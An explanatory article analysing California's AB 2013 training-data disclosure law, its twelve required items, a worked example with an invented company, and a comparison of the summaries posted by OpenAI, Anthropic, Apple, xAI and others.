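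The references to trademarks and patents add little. A trademark protects a name or logo against confusing commercial use, and a web crawl is full of names and logos. A patent protects an invention rather than descriptions of it, so it's hard to see what data "protected by patent" would be. A developer that answers yes doesn't have to specify whether it means copyright, trademark or patent.

### Personal information

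Developers must state whether the datasets include personal information, as California's consumer privacy act defines it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), a proposal to amend the act, reprints the definition, which covers information that "identifies, relates to, describes," or could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, to a particular consumer or household. Examples include names, postal and email addresses, browsing history, employment details, and guesses about a person's preferences. A "consumer" is a California resident, so a dataset about people in Ohio wouldn't count. That limit rarely matters for a web crawl, which is bound to include some of the state's roughly 39 million people.

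The act then excludes several kinds of information from the definition, including "publicly available" information. This has three categories:

- information lawfully made available from government records;
- information that a business reasonably believes the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public;
- information that the consumer disclosed to another person without restricting it to a specific audience, and that this person made available.

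SB 435 would have deleted the last category, but an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so all three are still law. The act also excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information on matters of public concern.

These exclusions cover much of what a crawler collects about Californians. A county property record that names a homeowner falls under the first category, and a baker's public blog post about her own divorce falls under the second. *A Mini-Guide to Making Sense of Personal Information* (2026), from the state privacy regulator CalPrivacy, cautiously supports both conclusions. It lists public property records and social media posts that people choose to make public among the things that "may not" be personal information. A newspaper report naming a driver in a fatal crash comes from widely distributed media and probably also concerns a public matter. The third category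 probably excludes a wedding photograph posted by a guest, provided the couple set no limits on who could see it.

The last page is a stolen spreadsheet of patients' names and diagnoses. No category excludes it, because nobody lawfully made it available and the patients disclosed their diagnoses to a clinic in confidence. Such pages do end up in training data. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool, and they describe a person who found their own leaked medical records in LAION-5B, the earlier image dataset. They estimate that at least 136,000 of CommonPool's images show résumés. Those are harder to classify, since a job seeker may have posted a résumé publicly, or a recruiter may have left it on an unprotected server.

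A developer must answer for the datasets as a whole, so one record outside the exclusions is enough to require a yes. The exclusion of publicly available information therefore greatly reduces how much of a crawl counts as personal information, but it will rarely change the answer. To answer no, a developer would have to rely on the words "reasonable basis to believe" and argue that it reasonably took everything on the open web to be lawfully public. That argument is weak for a collection of billions of items, and weaker still where the dataset comes with a warning. CommonPool's makers, for example, wrote that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset".

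In 2024 the Legislature considered settling the question for scraped data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) analyzes AB 1008, another bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Under the version analyzed, information gathered from websites by automated mass extraction did not count as publicly available. She argued that data breaches had put Californians' details online without their consent, and that AI systems trained on those details could repeat them. A coalition of industry groups replied that the way public information is collected doesn't make it private, and that the clause would violate the First Amendment. Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the clause.

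The removal leaves the exclusion available for scraped pages, but doesn't mean every scraped page qualifies. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo to the privacy agency's board, Mahoney (2024) called the bill's remaining changes to the definition of "publicly available" non-substantive and wrote that generative AI systems typically train on information that "can often include" personal information under the act. The agency's staff evidently thought some training data would still count as personal information despite the exclusion. Hong and colleagues would go further and rethink what counts as publicly available, to limit AI built on indiscriminate scraping.

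The second category depends on what "a business" reasonably believes, and the privacy act's definition of that word excludes most students, hobbyists and government agencies. AB 2013 adjusts for them in the security exemption, but not here. Read literally, the law would let Google rely on the second category but not a student who scraped the baker's blog. A court would probably avoid that result, since there is no obvious reason to treat the student more strictly.

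User conversations are a simpler case because people don't publish what they tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A developer that trains on these conversations should answer yes unless it has deidentified them. Deleting the names isn't enough, because the privacy act requires that nobody could reasonably link the information to a particular consumer. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to reidentify anyone, and contractually bind everyone who receives the data.

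### Aggregate consumer information

Developers must state separately whether the datasets include aggregate consumer information. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines this as information about a group of consumers that has had individual identities removed and isn't reasonably linkable to any consumer, household or device. An example is "Forty percent of our users in Fresno asked about taxes in April." The definition isn't limited to statistics the developer compiled itself, so a web crawl containing a census table about Californians seems to require a yes here too.

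The act's definitions of personal information and aggregate information both exclude deidentified individual records. A developer that trained on a million properly deidentified conversations could therefore report that its data included neither. A reader would have to learn about the conversations from the items on sources and types.

### Cleaning, dates and synthetic data

Developers must disclose whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. Every developer of a language model processes its data, if only by splitting text into tokens, so for these models only the stated purpose is informative. The law doesn't require developers to describe the method or how well it worked.

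CommonPool shows how much a summary can leave out. Its makers downloaded 16.8 billion samples, then cut them by about 24 percent, to 12.8 billion, by removing sexual and toxic material and items that matched their test sets. They also ran a face-detection program so that faces would be blurred by default in users' copies. Hong and colleagues estimate that the program missed at least 100 million images of real faces. A developer that had done the same work could write "we blurred faces to protect privacy". That would be accurate and would satisfy the law, but readers would not learn from it that the program had missed any faces.

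This item covers only modifications "by the developer". A company that used a dataset someone else had filtered, and made no changes of its own, could omit the filtering, which would give the impression that the data was raw.

The first of two items on dates is the period in which the data "were collected", with a notice if collection is continuing. A 1950 novel that a crawler copied in 2021 counts as 2021 data, because the period is based on collection rather than creation. The law doesn't specify whether it means collection by the developer or by whoever compiled the dataset. CommonPool draws on web archives from 2014 to 2022, but a developer that downloaded it in 2025 would have fetched the pictures that year, when some addresses might have led to different pictures. The fullest answer would give both periods.

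The second is the dates the developer first used the datasets. No item covers last use, so readers can't tell whether a dataset was still used for the newest version. The law permits ranges for the number of data points but doesn't mention them for dates of first use. That suggests the Legislature expected actual dates, though a month and year should be precise enough for a "high-level" document.

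Finally, developers must disclose whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". The law defines this as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Having a model write new practice questions based on real ones clearly meets this definition. Making flipped or cropped copies of photographs arguably does too, though engineers have done this for many years and don't usually call the results synthetic data. A web crawl may contain millions of pages that other people wrote with AI, but a developer that only collected those pages hasn't generated any data.

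A developer need only answer yes or no on whether it used synthetic data. It may also explain why it needed the data, and this is the only item where the law expressly makes part of the answer optional. The developer doesn't have to disclose how much of the training data was synthetic or which model produced it, although the risks that the Assembly committee's consultant described depend heavily on the amount.

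### Words the law leaves open

The law doesn't define "dataset", so a developer has to decide what counts as one before applying these items. Common Crawl publishes its archive in separate installments, and a developer that used sixty of them could count sixty datasets or one. It could even combine all its material into a single file and describe that. The choice matters less now that developers don't have to describe each dataset separately, but it still affects the dates of first use and the distinction between labeled and unlabeled data.

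The law doesn't define "high-level" either. The Assembly committee's worry about competitors suggests a rough upper limit on detail, but there is no lower limit. In its briefing on the bill, Pillsbury treated the right level of detail as an open question. Developers can reasonably rely on the phrase to shorten an answer, but not to omit an item, because the law requires the summary to include all twelve.

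The phrase "including, but not limited to" appears twice, first for the documentation as a whole and again for the summary inside it. The law introduces the contents of the documentation with "all of the following" but then lists only the summary. This is a drafting accident from June 2024, when amendments moved the synthetic-data disclosure into the summary.

Both lists are open-ended, so a developer that covers all twelve items can't be sure its summary is complete. Courts usually limit such wording to things similar to those listed. California might then be able to ask for the share of each language in the data, but probably not for the electricity used in training. At the November 2026 hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer what limits the state's power to demand information. xAI argues that the law is too vague to be constitutional.

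The documentation covers data used to "train" the system, but the law also says that the summary covers datasets used in its "development", a broader word in ordinary English. Engineers often test a dataset on a small trial model and then reject it. They also train separate programs to pick out well-written web pages, using examples that the main model never sees. Both activities are part of development, but neither is training the system in the usual sense. For rejected data, it is better to read "development" narrowly, because the summary is part of documentation about training data and readers gain little from a list of things the model didn't learn from. The examples used to train the page-picking program are harder to decide, because they influence what the model learns.

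### One developer, two summaries

An invented company shows how far two answers to the same list can differ. Quillfish makes an assistant that writes and illustrates lesson materials, and it plans to release a new version in June 2026. It has three datasets:

- *A web crawl.* Quillfish took 4.1 billion pages from Common Crawl and kept 1.3 billion, which contain about 1.6 trillion tokens.
- *An image library.* It licensed nine million captioned photographs from an agency called Harbor Stock.
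- *User conversations.* It has kept six million conversations from its previous assistant, and the collection grows by about 300,000 a month.

The developer also used 20,000 of the real conversations as seeds to generate 400,000 artificial ones. Its lawyers draft a minimal summary, and its engineers draft a detailed one.

| Item | Minimal version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public internet data, licensors and users | Common Crawl; Harbor Stock; users of our previous assistant |
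| 2. Purpose | The data helps the assistant write and illustrate lessons | Web pages teach language and facts, photographs teach drawing, and conversations teach it to handle teachers' requests |
| 3. Number of data points | More than one billion | 1.3 billion pages (1.6 trillion tokens); 9 million photographs; about 6 million conversations |
| 4. Types of data points | Text and photographs | Unlabeled web text, 88 percent English; photographs labeled with captions; unlabeled conversations |
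| 5. Copyright, trademark, patent | The datasets may include protected material | Yes: most web pages and all the photographs are under copyright, and many show trademarks |
| 6. Purchased or licensed | Some datasets were licensed | We licensed the photographs in 2024 and use conversations under our terms of service; we neither bought nor licensed the web pages |
| 7. Personal information | The datasets may include personal information | Yes, in the conversations and in some web pages |
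| 8. Aggregate consumer information | The datasets may include it | Yes, in published statistics on web pages |
| 9. Cleaning | We filtered the data for quality and safety | We removed 2.8 billion duplicate, spam or adult pages, and deleted phone numbers from conversations to protect privacy |
| 10. Collection period | 2005 to the present; collection is ongoing | Web pages 2019–2025; photographs 2005–2024; conversations since September 2024, ongoing |
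| 11. First use | 2025 | Web pages May 2025; photographs August 2025; conversations November 2025 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes | Yes: 400,000 conversations generated from 20,000 real ones, to cover rare requests |

The text clearly supports several of the lawyers' short answers. Their sentence about purpose is enough, and so is their sentence about cleaning, because it gives a reason. "More than one billion" is a general range, even though it hides that photographs and conversations together make up only about 1 percent of the data points. The single collection period is accurate and includes the required notice, although a reader might wrongly think that Quillfish had web pages from 2005. "Yes" fully answers the item on synthetic data.

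Other short answers also fall below what the law requires. An item that begins with "whether" calls for a yes or a no, so "may include" doesn't answer it. Quillfish has no excuse for uncertainty about copyright or personal information, since it signed a license for nine million photographs and holds its users' conversations. The lawyers also omit the captions, although the law requires the type of label for a labeled dataset. For "the dates the datasets were first used", they give only "2025", although Quillfish knows the month for each one.

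The item on sources is the most open to dispute. "Public internet data" describes a kind of data without identifying where Quillfish obtained it, and "licensors" doesn't identify anyone. Elsewhere in the list, the Legislature used "types" and "general characteristics" when it wanted only categories, which suggests that "the sources or owners" means particular ones. The lawyers would reply that a high-level summary can describe sources in groups. The wording favors the engineers, but not strongly enough to make the lawyers' answer clearly unlawful.

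Elsewhere, the engineers disclosed much more than the law requires, including the count in tokens, the share of English, the number of pages removed, the year of the photograph license and the details of the synthetic conversations. The law also doesn't require a separate answer for each dataset on most items, but it's hard to describe three such different collections clearly without one.

Quillfish could meet the plain requirements by correcting the lawyers' draft. The corrected draft would answer yes on copyright, personal information and aggregate information, mention the captions, and give the three months of first use. To be safe on sources, it would also name Common Crawl and Harbor Stock. A photographer who had sold pictures through Harbor Stock would then know which agency to ask about them.

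## What developers have published

The summaries that large developers have posted under AB 2013 look more like the draft by Quillfish's lawyers than the one by its engineers. The companies describe their training data in broad categories, give its size as billions or trillions, and often write "may include" where the law calls for a yes or no. OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and xAI name no datasets. Their answers still differ, especially on copyright, dates and which models they cover.

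### Where the summaries are

The law requires developers to post their summaries on their own websites but doesn't specify a page, and companies have chosen different places. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is an article of about 270 words in the company's help center. Anthropic put a PDF in its online trust center, and Google used the site where it publishes its transparency reports. Apple (2026) published more than 700 words on a legal page dated 1 January 2026.

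xAI (2025) put its disclosure at the very end of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a safety policy that it wrote to comply with a different California law, on catastrophic risks. The framework's date is 30 December 2025, one day after xAI sued to block AB 2013. The company therefore published something under the law while arguing that the law was unconstitutional.

Smaller developers have also posted disclosures. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, has a list of help-center questions called *AI Models and Training Data*. Each question, such as "How much data do you use?", has its own page. QuillBot offers the list under section 3111 "and similar, applicable laws", so it seems to have written one set of answers for several jurisdictions. Meta's page "AI at Meta: Transparency about our training data" has the headings "Data sources" and "Intended purpose", which match the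 first two items on California's list of required disclosures.

Even lawyers who followed the subject could miss a summary. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a client alert of 16 January, compared the OpenAI and Anthropic documents and remarked on the lack of documentation from other developers. Yet Apple's and xAI's documents both have earlier dates. Those dates don't prove when the documents went online, but it's more likely that the firm overlooked them, since one of them is on the last page of a policy about biological weapons and cyberattacks, where few people would look for it.

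It would be hard to count the developers that have posted nothing, because AB 2013 doesn't require developers to notify the state and there is no official list of the companies it covers. To calculate a compliance rate, someone would have to draw up that list, decide whether it should include fine-tuners and business suppliers, whose coverage is disputed, and then search each website thoroughly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only that major providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted documents. Together with Apple, Meta, xAI and QuillBot, that makes seven companies. Most are very large, and they don't represent the start-ups, city governments and hobbyists that the law also covers.

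If the law covers a developer that has posted nothing, that developer has fairly clearly broken it. A summary that skips an item is harder to judge, because the developer may say that another sentence answers it. A vague answer is harder still to judge, because the law requires only a "high-level" summary. No court or official has yet found that any of these companies' summaries breaks the law.

Anthropic's PDF shows some signs of haste. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, noticed that the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT" and the letters "ACP". He guesses that the letters might stand for Agent Communication Protocol, but lawyers commonly use them for "attorney-client privileged", which would suit a draft better. He also ran the text through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which classified the whole document as AI-generated. The law doesn't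 require a human author. The important question is whether anyone checked the answers against Anthropic's records, and Johnston acknowledges that an outsider can't easily tell.

### Four companies' answers side by side

The table omits the disclosure item about purpose, which the companies answer with statements of their general aims. For example, OpenAI wants its systems to understand human language and the world, and xAI wants models that are "maximally truth-seeking". The entries for Anthropic come from Goodwin and Johnston, who quote the company's PDF at length.

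| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apple | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, synthetic data | Public web pages, third parties, users, human evaluators, synthetic data | Public web pages, licensed or purchased data, open-source data, user studies, synthetic data | Public internet data, third parties, users (except for Grok 1), contractors, internally generated data |
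| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens | Trillions of data points | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data | Text, images, audio, code; labels such as captions and transcriptions | No medium or label given |
| Copyright, trademark, patent | May include copyrighted data; also public domain data | May include protected material; also public domain data | Yes; also public domain data | Public domain data, and data xAI has "the necessary rights" to use |
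| Purchased or licensed | Mentions partnerships only | Mentions commercial arrangements | Yes | Yes, for certain datasets |
| Personal information | May include it | May include it, incidentally | No direct answer | May include it, incidentally |
| Aggregate consumer information | May include it | May include it, if present in the sources | May use trends from users who opt in | May include it, incidentally |
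| Cleaning or processing | Yes, for performance and accuracy | Yes, including steps to obscure sensitive data | Yes, with methods | Yes, to support stages of training |
| Collection period | From about 2018, ongoing | Varies by model; refers to system cards | Text from 2018, images from 2020, ongoing | From March 2023, ongoing |
| First use | 2021 | No date | Text 2018, images 2020 | Month training began, for eight models |
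| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four companies give a clear yes on only two items, processing and synthetic data. Apple says its synthetic data includes image captions, question-and-answer pairs, and other language data. xAI uses synthetic data in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. It also lists "internally generated data" among its pre-training material but doesn't say whether people or models generated it.

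### Sources

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI list almost the same sources: public material, data from other companies, contributions from users and paid workers, and data the developers generated themselves. Anthropic also explains that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler. Goodwin pointed out that OpenAI does not explain in its summary how it collects public data.

OpenAI does explain this in another help article, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, which names its crawler, GPTBot, and tells website owners how to block it with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. OpenAI also says there that it doesn't intentionally gather data from the dark web or from sources known to be behind paywalls, and that it filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information. An author who read only the summary California requires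 would therefore learn less about web data than someone who read OpenAI's ordinary help pages.

Anthropic had published most of its list before the law took effect, in the system card for Claude 4. A system card is the technical report that a developer releases with a new model. This one mentioned public internet data, nonpublic data from third parties, data from labeling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated internally. Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores AI companies on openness, quotes the card in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

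Apple's summary describes its crawler, Applebot, in more detail than the other companies' summaries describe theirs. Applebot doesn't collect pages behind a login or paywall, and it follows robots.txt. A publisher can use that file to block Applebot entirely or just to stop Apple from using the site to train foundation models. Apple also mentions data from user studies and "open-sourced data", but it doesn't name any of the open-sourced collections.

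Meta is more specific about one source, its own services. Besides public and licensed data, it uses publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook, and people's interactions with its AI features. Meta revealed little by naming its own services, but its answer identifies where some of the data came from, unlike the phrase "publicly available data".

Johnston argues that Anthropic left out at least one major source. In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world", which it planned to cut up and scan. Johnston doubts that scanned books fit any of Anthropic's categories, unless the company hired another firm to do the scanning. This reading may be too strict, since Anthropic could describe a bought book as material from a third party. His argument is stronger for the pirated collections that litigation exposed, including Books3 and Library Genesis, because a reader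 wouldn't guess that a phrase about public internet content included them. His criticism assumes that Anthropic used these books for models released since 2022. If it did, the remaining question is how much a "high-level" summary may leave out.

### Size and types of data

Anthropic describes "large-scale datasets comprising billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content", while OpenAI and xAI both give their totals in trillions. Johnston calls Anthropic's figure an underestimate by four to six orders of magnitude and points out that Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens. That is 15,000 times one billion, or about four orders of magnitude more. Six orders of magnitude would imply a dataset of around a quadrillion tokens, for which he offers no evidence. If Claude's dataset is about as large as Llama 3's, "billions" isn't strictly false, but most readers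 would imagine something far smaller.

The other figures aren't very informative either. "Trillions" could mean 2 trillion or 900 trillion, and OpenAI's figure combines text, images, audio and video across all its systems. xAI's range, from trillions to tens of trillions of tokens, is narrower because it excludes datasets of 100 trillion or more. Apple counts "individual data points" without defining them, so readers can't tell whether its trillions are comparable with OpenAI's. If Apple counts each document or picture once, it has far more data than a developer with the same number of tokens.

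xAI arranged its disclosure in the order of the statute's twelve items, which makes one gap easy to see. Where the description of the types of data points should come, it repeats its sentence about sources word for word and then lists training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It doesn't mention text, images, code or labels.

Anthropic names four types of data, but Johnston questions whether the list is complete, because Claude has a voice mode and the list includes no audio. He acknowledges that Anthropic may have used another company's software for speech. The document is also inconsistent, because Anthropic's answer on size includes "multimedia content" but the only media in its answer on types are text and images.

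### Copyright and licenses

Apple gives the plainest answer on copyright, stating without a "may" that its datasets include both public domain data and "data subject to intellectual property rights". However, its only examples are data it licensed directly and data under open-source licenses, both of which it has permission to use. Apple doesn't mention here that most of the pages Applebot collects are also under copyright, though a reader could infer this from the section on sources.

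OpenAI refers to "data that may be protected by copyright". OpenAI has collected web text since 2018 and can hardly doubt that some of it is copyrighted, so the wording reflects legal caution rather than missing records. OpenAI doesn't mention trademarks or patents. Anthropic writes that its data may include material covered by third parties' rights, "consistent with standard industry practice". The quoted phrase serves as a defense, since it implies that Anthropic did nothing unusual.

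Google takes a similar approach. Shen and colleagues quote its statement that datasets "may include or reference" protected material and that Google uses them "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". A company that relied on fair use could describe its use as "pursuant to law", so an author can't tell from the sentence whether Google had a license for her work or decided it didn't need one.

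xAI goes further than any of them. It asserts that it has "the necessary rights" to use its datasets for training and never mentions copyright, trademark or patent at all. It gives as one reason that it bought or licensed "certain datasets". For the rest, "necessary rights" could rest on fair use, which is the point that authors and AI companies dispute in court. xAI has answered a question about legality that the law didn't ask, while leaving a reader to infer that its data includes copyrighted work.

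xAI and Apple both say they purchased or licensed data. On this point, OpenAI mentions only data that it "partner[s] with third parties to access". Goodwin found that OpenAI's summary touches on each of the twelve items, but that is true only if mentioning a partnership counts as saying whether data was purchased or licensed. Most such deals presumably involve a license, but OpenAI could have said so.

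### Personal and aggregate information

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all write that their data "may" include personal information. All three also train on material from users, so their data does include personal information unless they have properly deidentified that material. xAI says its datasets may include personal information "incidentally", which is particularly hard to reconcile with its use of data from users for every model after Grok 1. According to Goodwin, Anthropic uses the same word but applies it to personal information in data from the internet, where it makes more sense.

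Google comes closer to a definite answer, stating that some of its datasets "include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". The law lists these as separate items, but "and/or" leaves unclear whether the datasets include both or only one.

Apple describes its precautions but doesn't say whether its training data includes personal information. It says it doesn't use customers' private personal data or their interactions to train its foundation models, filters out items such as social security and credit card numbers, and doesn't try to identify people from public data. It also lets people object to the crawling of web addresses that contain their personal data, such as a blog. This procedure suggests that Apple doesn't expect its filters to remove all personal data. Apple may be relying on the privacy act's exclusion of publicly available information, but it doesn't mention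 the exclusion.

The answers on aggregate consumer information are weaker still. Anthropic writes that its datasets may include it "to the extent such information is present" in its sources. Johnston correctly objects that this would be true of any dataset. Apple describes a program in which it may collect aggregated trends from users who agree to share device analytics, and it explains what the trends are for, but it doesn't state whether any of this enters the training data.

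Several companies included information the law doesn't require about people's choices over their data. OpenAI's users can opt out of training and can ask the company to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, though this doesn't necessarily remove it from the dataset. Goodwin describes Anthropic's use of user data as subject to an opt-out, but Anthropic's own phrase is "opted-in user contributions". The two descriptions differ on whether the company uses data from people who never made a choice. On a separate privacy page, *How do you use personal data in model training?*, Anthropic tells users that they can request deletion of their data but warns that such rights are limited and that requests about training data are complex to carry out.

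### Cleaning and processing

Most developers could satisfy the item on data cleaning in one sentence, as OpenAI does by saying that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. xAI's sentence is nearly circular, because the company says it processes data to facilitate pre-training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

Apple volunteered far more detail. It extracts plain text from web pages and filters out profanity, spam, unsafe material and financial data, using both simple rules and trained classifiers. It removes near-duplicates by converting short runs of words into numerical codes and comparing the codes, which is much faster than comparing every pair of documents in full. It also removes material that overlaps with common benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, because a model trained on the test questions would get misleadingly high scores.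 These methods are widely known, so Apple could describe them without revealing much about its choice of data. xAI's objection that disclosure would expose its trade secrets concerns the data itself as well as the methods.

Anthropic uses tools to obscure sensitive data where it considers them appropriate. It also trains its models to reduce the amount of personal information in their answers. Only the tools change the dataset, since the training could make a model less likely to repeat a telephone number even if every number remained in the data.

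### Dates

OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. The second date probably refers only to the systems that AB 2013 covers, those released since the start of 2022, because OpenAI had already released GPT-3 in 2020. Apple gives the same year for collection and first use, 2018 for text and 2020 for images. Both companies give only years, although the law calls for "the dates" of first use.

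The law does not specify whose collection of the data matters, and OpenAI, Apple and xAI all give dates starting from when they began their own collecting. The data can be much older than these dates. xAI's earliest date is March 2023, when the company was founded, but an archive it downloaded the next month could contain web pages from 2010.

On first use, xAI is the most precise of the four. It gives the approximate month in which training began for each of eight models:

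| Model | Training began |
|---|---|
| Grok 1 | August 2023 |
| Grok 1.5 | August 2023 |
| Grok 2 | February 2024 |
| Grok 3 | September 2024 |
| Grok 4 | September 2024 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | September 2024 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2024 |
| Grok 4.1 | May 2025 |

These are the dates when training started, and a dataset that xAI added partway through would have a later date. Four models share a starting month, which suggests that they came from the same initial training. Based on the release dates in xAI's court papers, Grok 1 had its limited release about three months after its training started, and Grok 4 was released about ten months after its training started.

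Johnston found no date of first use in Anthropic's summary or in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest public model when he wrote. This is a stronger criticism than his complaint about size, because the date is missing altogether. For the collection period, Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card. The law doesn't require a developer to put all its documentation in one file, so this could work if the cards contain the information, but Johnston found no collection period in the Opus 4.7 card. The Claude 4 card, as Stanford CRFM quotes it, describes public internet data "as of March 2025", which gives an end date but no start date.

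QuillBot's *When were the training datasets first used for training?* (2026), last updated on 31 March, answers in one sentence that the company has regularly trained AI models since its founding in 2017. It does not say when QuillBot first used any dataset in a product it sells now.

### One text for many models

None of these companies posted a full California summary for each model. OpenAI published one text for all its systems and doesn't name any of them. Google's statement covers generative features across Ads, Pixel, Search, YouTube and Gemini, according to Shen and colleagues. Readers can't tell whether data Google used for an advertising tool also went into its chatbot. Apple also covers all "the generative AI systems and services Apple offers" on one page.

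AB 2013 doesn't forbid a developer to cover several systems on one page. Section 3111 refers to documentation of the data used to train "the generative artificial intelligence system or service", and the singular gives some support to the view that each system needs its own summary, but the Civil Code has a general rule that the singular includes the plural. The better objection to a combined summary is that it may not describe any particular system. If a company used licensed photographs only for its image generator, a single list of sources would wrongly imply that its text model was trained on them too.

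The companies also differ in how they treat old models. xAI lists every main version back to Grok 1, which is consistent with its argument in court that the law covers all models released since 2022. OpenAI, like Apple, refers to systems that it "offers", and Anthropic limits its statement on collection periods to "current Claude models". This wording is consistent with the narrower reading, under which a developer needn't describe a model that it withdrew before 2026. OpenAI's dates go back far enough to include the data for its 2022 releases, but it doesn't name models, so a reader can't confirm that it meant to cover those releases.

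### Changes during 2026

Developers released many new models in 2026. They must post again with each release, but the California summaries changed little. OpenAI's wording was the same in August as in June, although the help center's "updated" label showed a later date. The phrases that Goodwin quoted in January were still there.

For European regulators, OpenAI wrote a separate document about a new model. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, covers that model and later releases in the same line, and OpenAI states in it that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. At the end of November, Popular AI still described OpenAI's California disclosure as grouping data across all of the company's systems and dating the start of collection to around 2018.

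An unchanged page doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to document GPT-6 Astra. The company could argue that its text was general enough to cover the new model on the day of release, because "trillions of tokens" from public, partner, user and synthetic sources described GPT-6 Astra as well as its predecessors. The argument is weakest on when datasets were first used, since a new model probably involved some that OpenAI hadn't used in 2021.

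In August, Apple's page of 1 January was still online with its original date. In December, Apple's *More Resources*, an index of legal pages, listed the California disclosure next to a page for the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic relies on system cards, which should keep its documentation current without changes to the PDF, but this can easily fail, as it did when the Opus 4.7 card omitted the collection period.

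xAI's disclosure became harder to find. The company replaced its safety framework on 30 June, and the new version, xAI (2026), has no section on training data. A reader who opens the current framework will therefore miss the disclosure, although Popular AI was still linking to the December 2025 file on 30 November 2026. That file ends with Grok 4.1. In July xAI prepared a European summary for a newer model, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens and gives 14 July as the model's European release date. If Californians could use Grok 4.5 as well, xAI owed documentation for it before they could do so. It could have posted that anywhere on its website, so its absence from the framework doesn't establish that xAI posted nothing.

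## What readers can learn from the summaries

According to ECJ, a law firm that reviewed the history of AB 2013, lawmakers' first aim was to build public confidence in AI. They also hoped to help buyers compare products and to expose bias, privacy problems and copyright problems. Each aim concerns a different group of readers, and the summaries posted so far contain little of what those readers would want to know.

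### Descriptions and access

Shen and colleagues call this mismatch the "specification gap," in which lawmakers announce a goal and then require disclosures that can't achieve it. It is one of three fallacies they find in laws on AI data transparency, along with an enforcement gap and an impact gap.

One way to measure the specification gap is to distinguish describing data from giving access to it. A description covers what the data contains, where it came from and how the developer processed it. The most limited form of access is a membership search, in which someone submits a web page or a book and learns whether the training data includes it. Fuller access lets outsiders examine a sample or the whole dataset.

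AB 2013 requires developers only to describe their training data. The table lists the minimum disclosure that Shen and colleagues think would serve each goal and compares it with the law's twelve items.

| Reader's goal | Least disclosure needed | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the data includes any personal information | Description of contents and collection | Yes |
| Find out whether your own name or likeness is in the data | Membership search | No |
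| Find out whether a particular work is in the data | Membership search | No |
| Check that the developer followed licensing law | Description of licensing | Partly: whether it bought or licensed datasets, but not the terms |
| Judge whether the data represents a population | Sample or full access | No |
| Choose products made with fairly paid labor | Details about data workers | No |

AB 2013 requires companies to disclose enough for someone who only wants to avoid products trained on personal information. But the answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too vague for her to do so, because all three wrote that their data "may" include such information.

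### Artists and people worried about privacy

An illustrator can't tell from the large developers' copyright statements whether they used her drawings, though she can rule some out from the dates. xAI began training Grok 1 in August 2023, so a drawing she first posted in 2025 can't have been in the original training data. But she can't confirm from any summary that a developer used her work. For that she would need a membership search, or at least the names of the datasets, since she could search a public one herself.

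OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told a legislative panel on 8 December 2025 that California shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He pointed to OpenAI's contracts with news organizations such as the Associated Press. Deals like that are of little use to an illustrator working alone, who has much less to bargain with.

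Even a membership search can mislead. Shen and colleagues note that a search for exact words misses paraphrases and translations. They also cite experiments in which language models completed, word for word, passages that weren't in their training data, because the models could assemble them from fragments. A novelist who gets a chatbot to recite a paragraph from her book therefore has good evidence, but not proof, that the developer used it. And if courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, knowing that the developer used her book won't protect her.

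A patient whose clinic lost his records in a data breach similarly can't learn from a general "yes" on personal information whether the training data includes his own. California's consumer privacy act lets him ask a business what it holds about him, but people who asked AI companies got poor answers. Breunig (2023) describes one such request in *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI*. OpenAI's support staff told him they had searched the training data for his "verified personal data", although he had never given them any. He concluded that they had searched only for his name or hadn't searched at all. He knew that Common Crawl contained his personal web pages, including his email address.

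Researchers at UCLA and USC also had no success with requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the request for training data, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. The experts asked the state's privacy agency to confirm that Californians have a right to know whether a business trained generative AI on their personal information.

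The summaries are more useful for deciding what to type into a chatbot. OpenAI and xAI list users among their sources of training data, while Apple says it doesn't train its foundation models on customers' private data or interactions. Readers can act on that difference by opting out or choosing another product. But OpenAI and Anthropic also discuss their use of personal data on their help and privacy pages, so AB 2013 adds little for their customers.

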